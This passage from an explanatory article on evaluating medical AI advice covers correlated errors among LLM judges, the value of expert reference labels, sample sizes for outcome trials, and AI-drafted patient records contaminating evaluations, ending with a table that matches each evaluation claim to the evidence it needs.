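- The judges' errors are independent, so among unsafe answers, or among safe ones, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's.

A developer can choose two sets of responses with different shares of unsafe ones. The judges are probably not equally accurate on both sets if the sets come from different versions of a chatbot. The least plausible assumption is that the judges' errors are independent, because language models make many of the same errors. Among the nine judges in Kohli's study, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so no pair was independent.

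Shared errors can bias the method's estimates without being detectable from the judges' verdicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and two judges with the same gap in knowledge treat 40 of the unsafe answers as safe. Each judge independently flags 90% of the other 60 unsafe answers and 2% of the remaining 940 answers. Two judges with independent errors would produce the same pattern of verdicts if only 60 answers were unsafe. The method would therefore report that 6% of answers are unsafe and that each judge catches 90% of them, when the true figures are 10% and 55%. Its statistical model would fit the data perfectly, and adding judges with the same gap wouldn't change the result.

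Diagnostic researchers have long known about this problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often share errors because they work in similar ways, such as by measuring the same substance in the blood. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006) concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Statisticians can build models that allow for dependence, but according to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that data without a reference standard can hardly ever show which model is right.

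In simulations reported in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, latent-class models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased results, but these were still much better than the results of treating a single imperfect test as the truth. Two judges and a latent-class model may likewise be better than one unchecked judge.

Having experts mark some of the cases makes the estimates much more reliable. Albert and Dodd found that a reference standard for even a small share of cases made the estimates insensitive to assumptions about how errors depend on one another. Ameur and colleagues simulated a method that used three judges and no expert marks, and its average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more dependent. When experts marked a random 10% of the results, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

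### What an outcome trial costs

Patient outcomes avoid the problem of shared opinions, but they need many more people. To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size) needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group.

| Failure rate without the system | Failure rate with it | Patients per group |
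|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,100 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |

Preventing a quarter of treatment failures would be a large benefit, but when failure is as rare as it was in the Kenyan clinics, a trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to detect that benefit. Among patients who are ten times as likely to have a bad outcome, 900 per group are enough.

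These figures assume that patients' results are independent. If a trial randomises clinicians, patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, which multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of patients per clinician and c is the correlation between their results. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.89, and the trial would need about 20,400 patients per group.

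A trial needs even more patients if clinicians ignore some of the advice. If they follow it for only half of the patients who could benefit, the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.75% instead of 1.5%. Detecting that smaller drop would take about 46,200 patients per group before any allowance for clustering.

If enrolling and phoning each patient cost $10, the trial with 20,400 patients per group would cost about $408,000, while 400 expert marks at the Rwandan price would cost about $3,700. A developer can't run the trial for every version of a system, but can afford it for one that will advise millions of people.

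### Cheaper evidence about patients

A study usually needs fewer patients to detect a change in a measurement on a scale than a change in how often a rare event occurs. Suppose advice about painkillers lowers average systolic blood pressure by 3 points, and the standard deviation between patients is 15. About 390 patients per group would be enough to detect the difference. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, so the result would support a claim about patients' health only if earlier research had established that such a fall prevents strokes or kidney damage.

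Laboratory results can also replace the experts' marks in prediction-powered inference. If 400 randomly chosen patients have a kidney function test, the developer can compare each result with the judge's score for the advice and use the differences to correct the judge's other scores. The sample must be random because results already in the record come mostly from patients whose clinician suspected a problem.

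Counting repeat visits costs almost nothing because clinics already record them, but the counts are easy to misread. A patient who doesn't come back may have recovered, gone to another clinic or died. The Kenyan follow-up calls showed that scoring care by a simple count can even reward bad prescribing. Phoning a random sample of the patients who didn't return would show what share had recovered.

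A second clinician can examine the patient on the same day, without seeing the system's advice. This costs about as much as another appointment and can reveal symptoms that the first clinician never wrote down. It is the best of these options for checking a diagnosis when no laboratory test exists. But clinicians share habits and can overlook the same things, as the missed cases of anaemia in Nigeria showed. A second examination followed by a routine set of tests would cover both the unrecorded symptoms and the shared omissions.

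### When AI helped write the record

Patient records are a useful anchor only if they are independent of the models being evaluated, but hospitals now use models to help write them. A developer who checks a model against those records may be comparing its output with text that a similar model helped write.

Suppose software drafts the note for the woman on lisinopril and leaves out her swollen ankles. A chatbot reads the note and recommends ibuprofen. Because the note omits the swelling, the judge finds nothing in it that conflicts with the advice, and neither would a physician who saw only the note.

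Diagnoses in the record can also mislead if clinicians see a model's suggestion and sometimes adopt it, because the record will then match the model more often even though the model is no more accurate. Similarly, doctors who see a judge model's verdict before marking an answer inflate its agreement with them.

The longer notes in the Kenyan clinics suggest that AI help changes records. But the study doesn't show how many of the added words described something new about the patient, so we can't judge from it how badly such records would mislead an evaluation.

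Developers can reduce the risk by using records from before a clinic adopted AI, or from clinics that don't use it. In clinics that use AI, the software should log which passages and diagnoses a model drafted. Clinicians can also write down their own assessment before they see the model's advice, as health workers did in Nigeria.

Laboratory values, hospital admissions and deaths are harder to contaminate because no model writes them. But a model may have influenced who was tested. If clinicians order kidney tests mainly when the software suggests them, the record will contain few results for patients the software overlooked.

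### Matching the anchor to the use

The table gives the weakest anchor that could support each use of an evaluation, provided that the anchor is independent of the judge and the sample is large enough for the decision.

| Intended use | Weakest anchor that could support it |
|---|---|
| Finding faults for developers to fix | A clinician confirms that each reported fault is real and could plausibly occur |
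| Ranking versions during development | Blinded clinicians mark a random sample of new answers from each version |
| Training a system on the judge's score | Blinded clinicians mark new answers at intervals during training, including for faults the rubric omits |
| Publishing a pass rate | Experts mark a random sample from the version in question, and the developer reports the corrected rate with its confidence interval |
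| Choosing cases for clinicians to review | Clinicians also check a random sample of the cases that the judge did not select |
| Replacing a clinical panel on safety | Several relevant specialists with the full record mark enough unsafe answers to measure how many the judge misses |
| Claiming that a chatbot is safe with the public | Clinicians mark conversations with real users |
| Claiming more accurate diagnoses | Laboratory results or a second examination, chosen without regard to the system's advice |
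| Claiming that patients do better | A randomised trial of patient outcomes, or of a behaviour or measurement that earlier trials have reliably linked to them |
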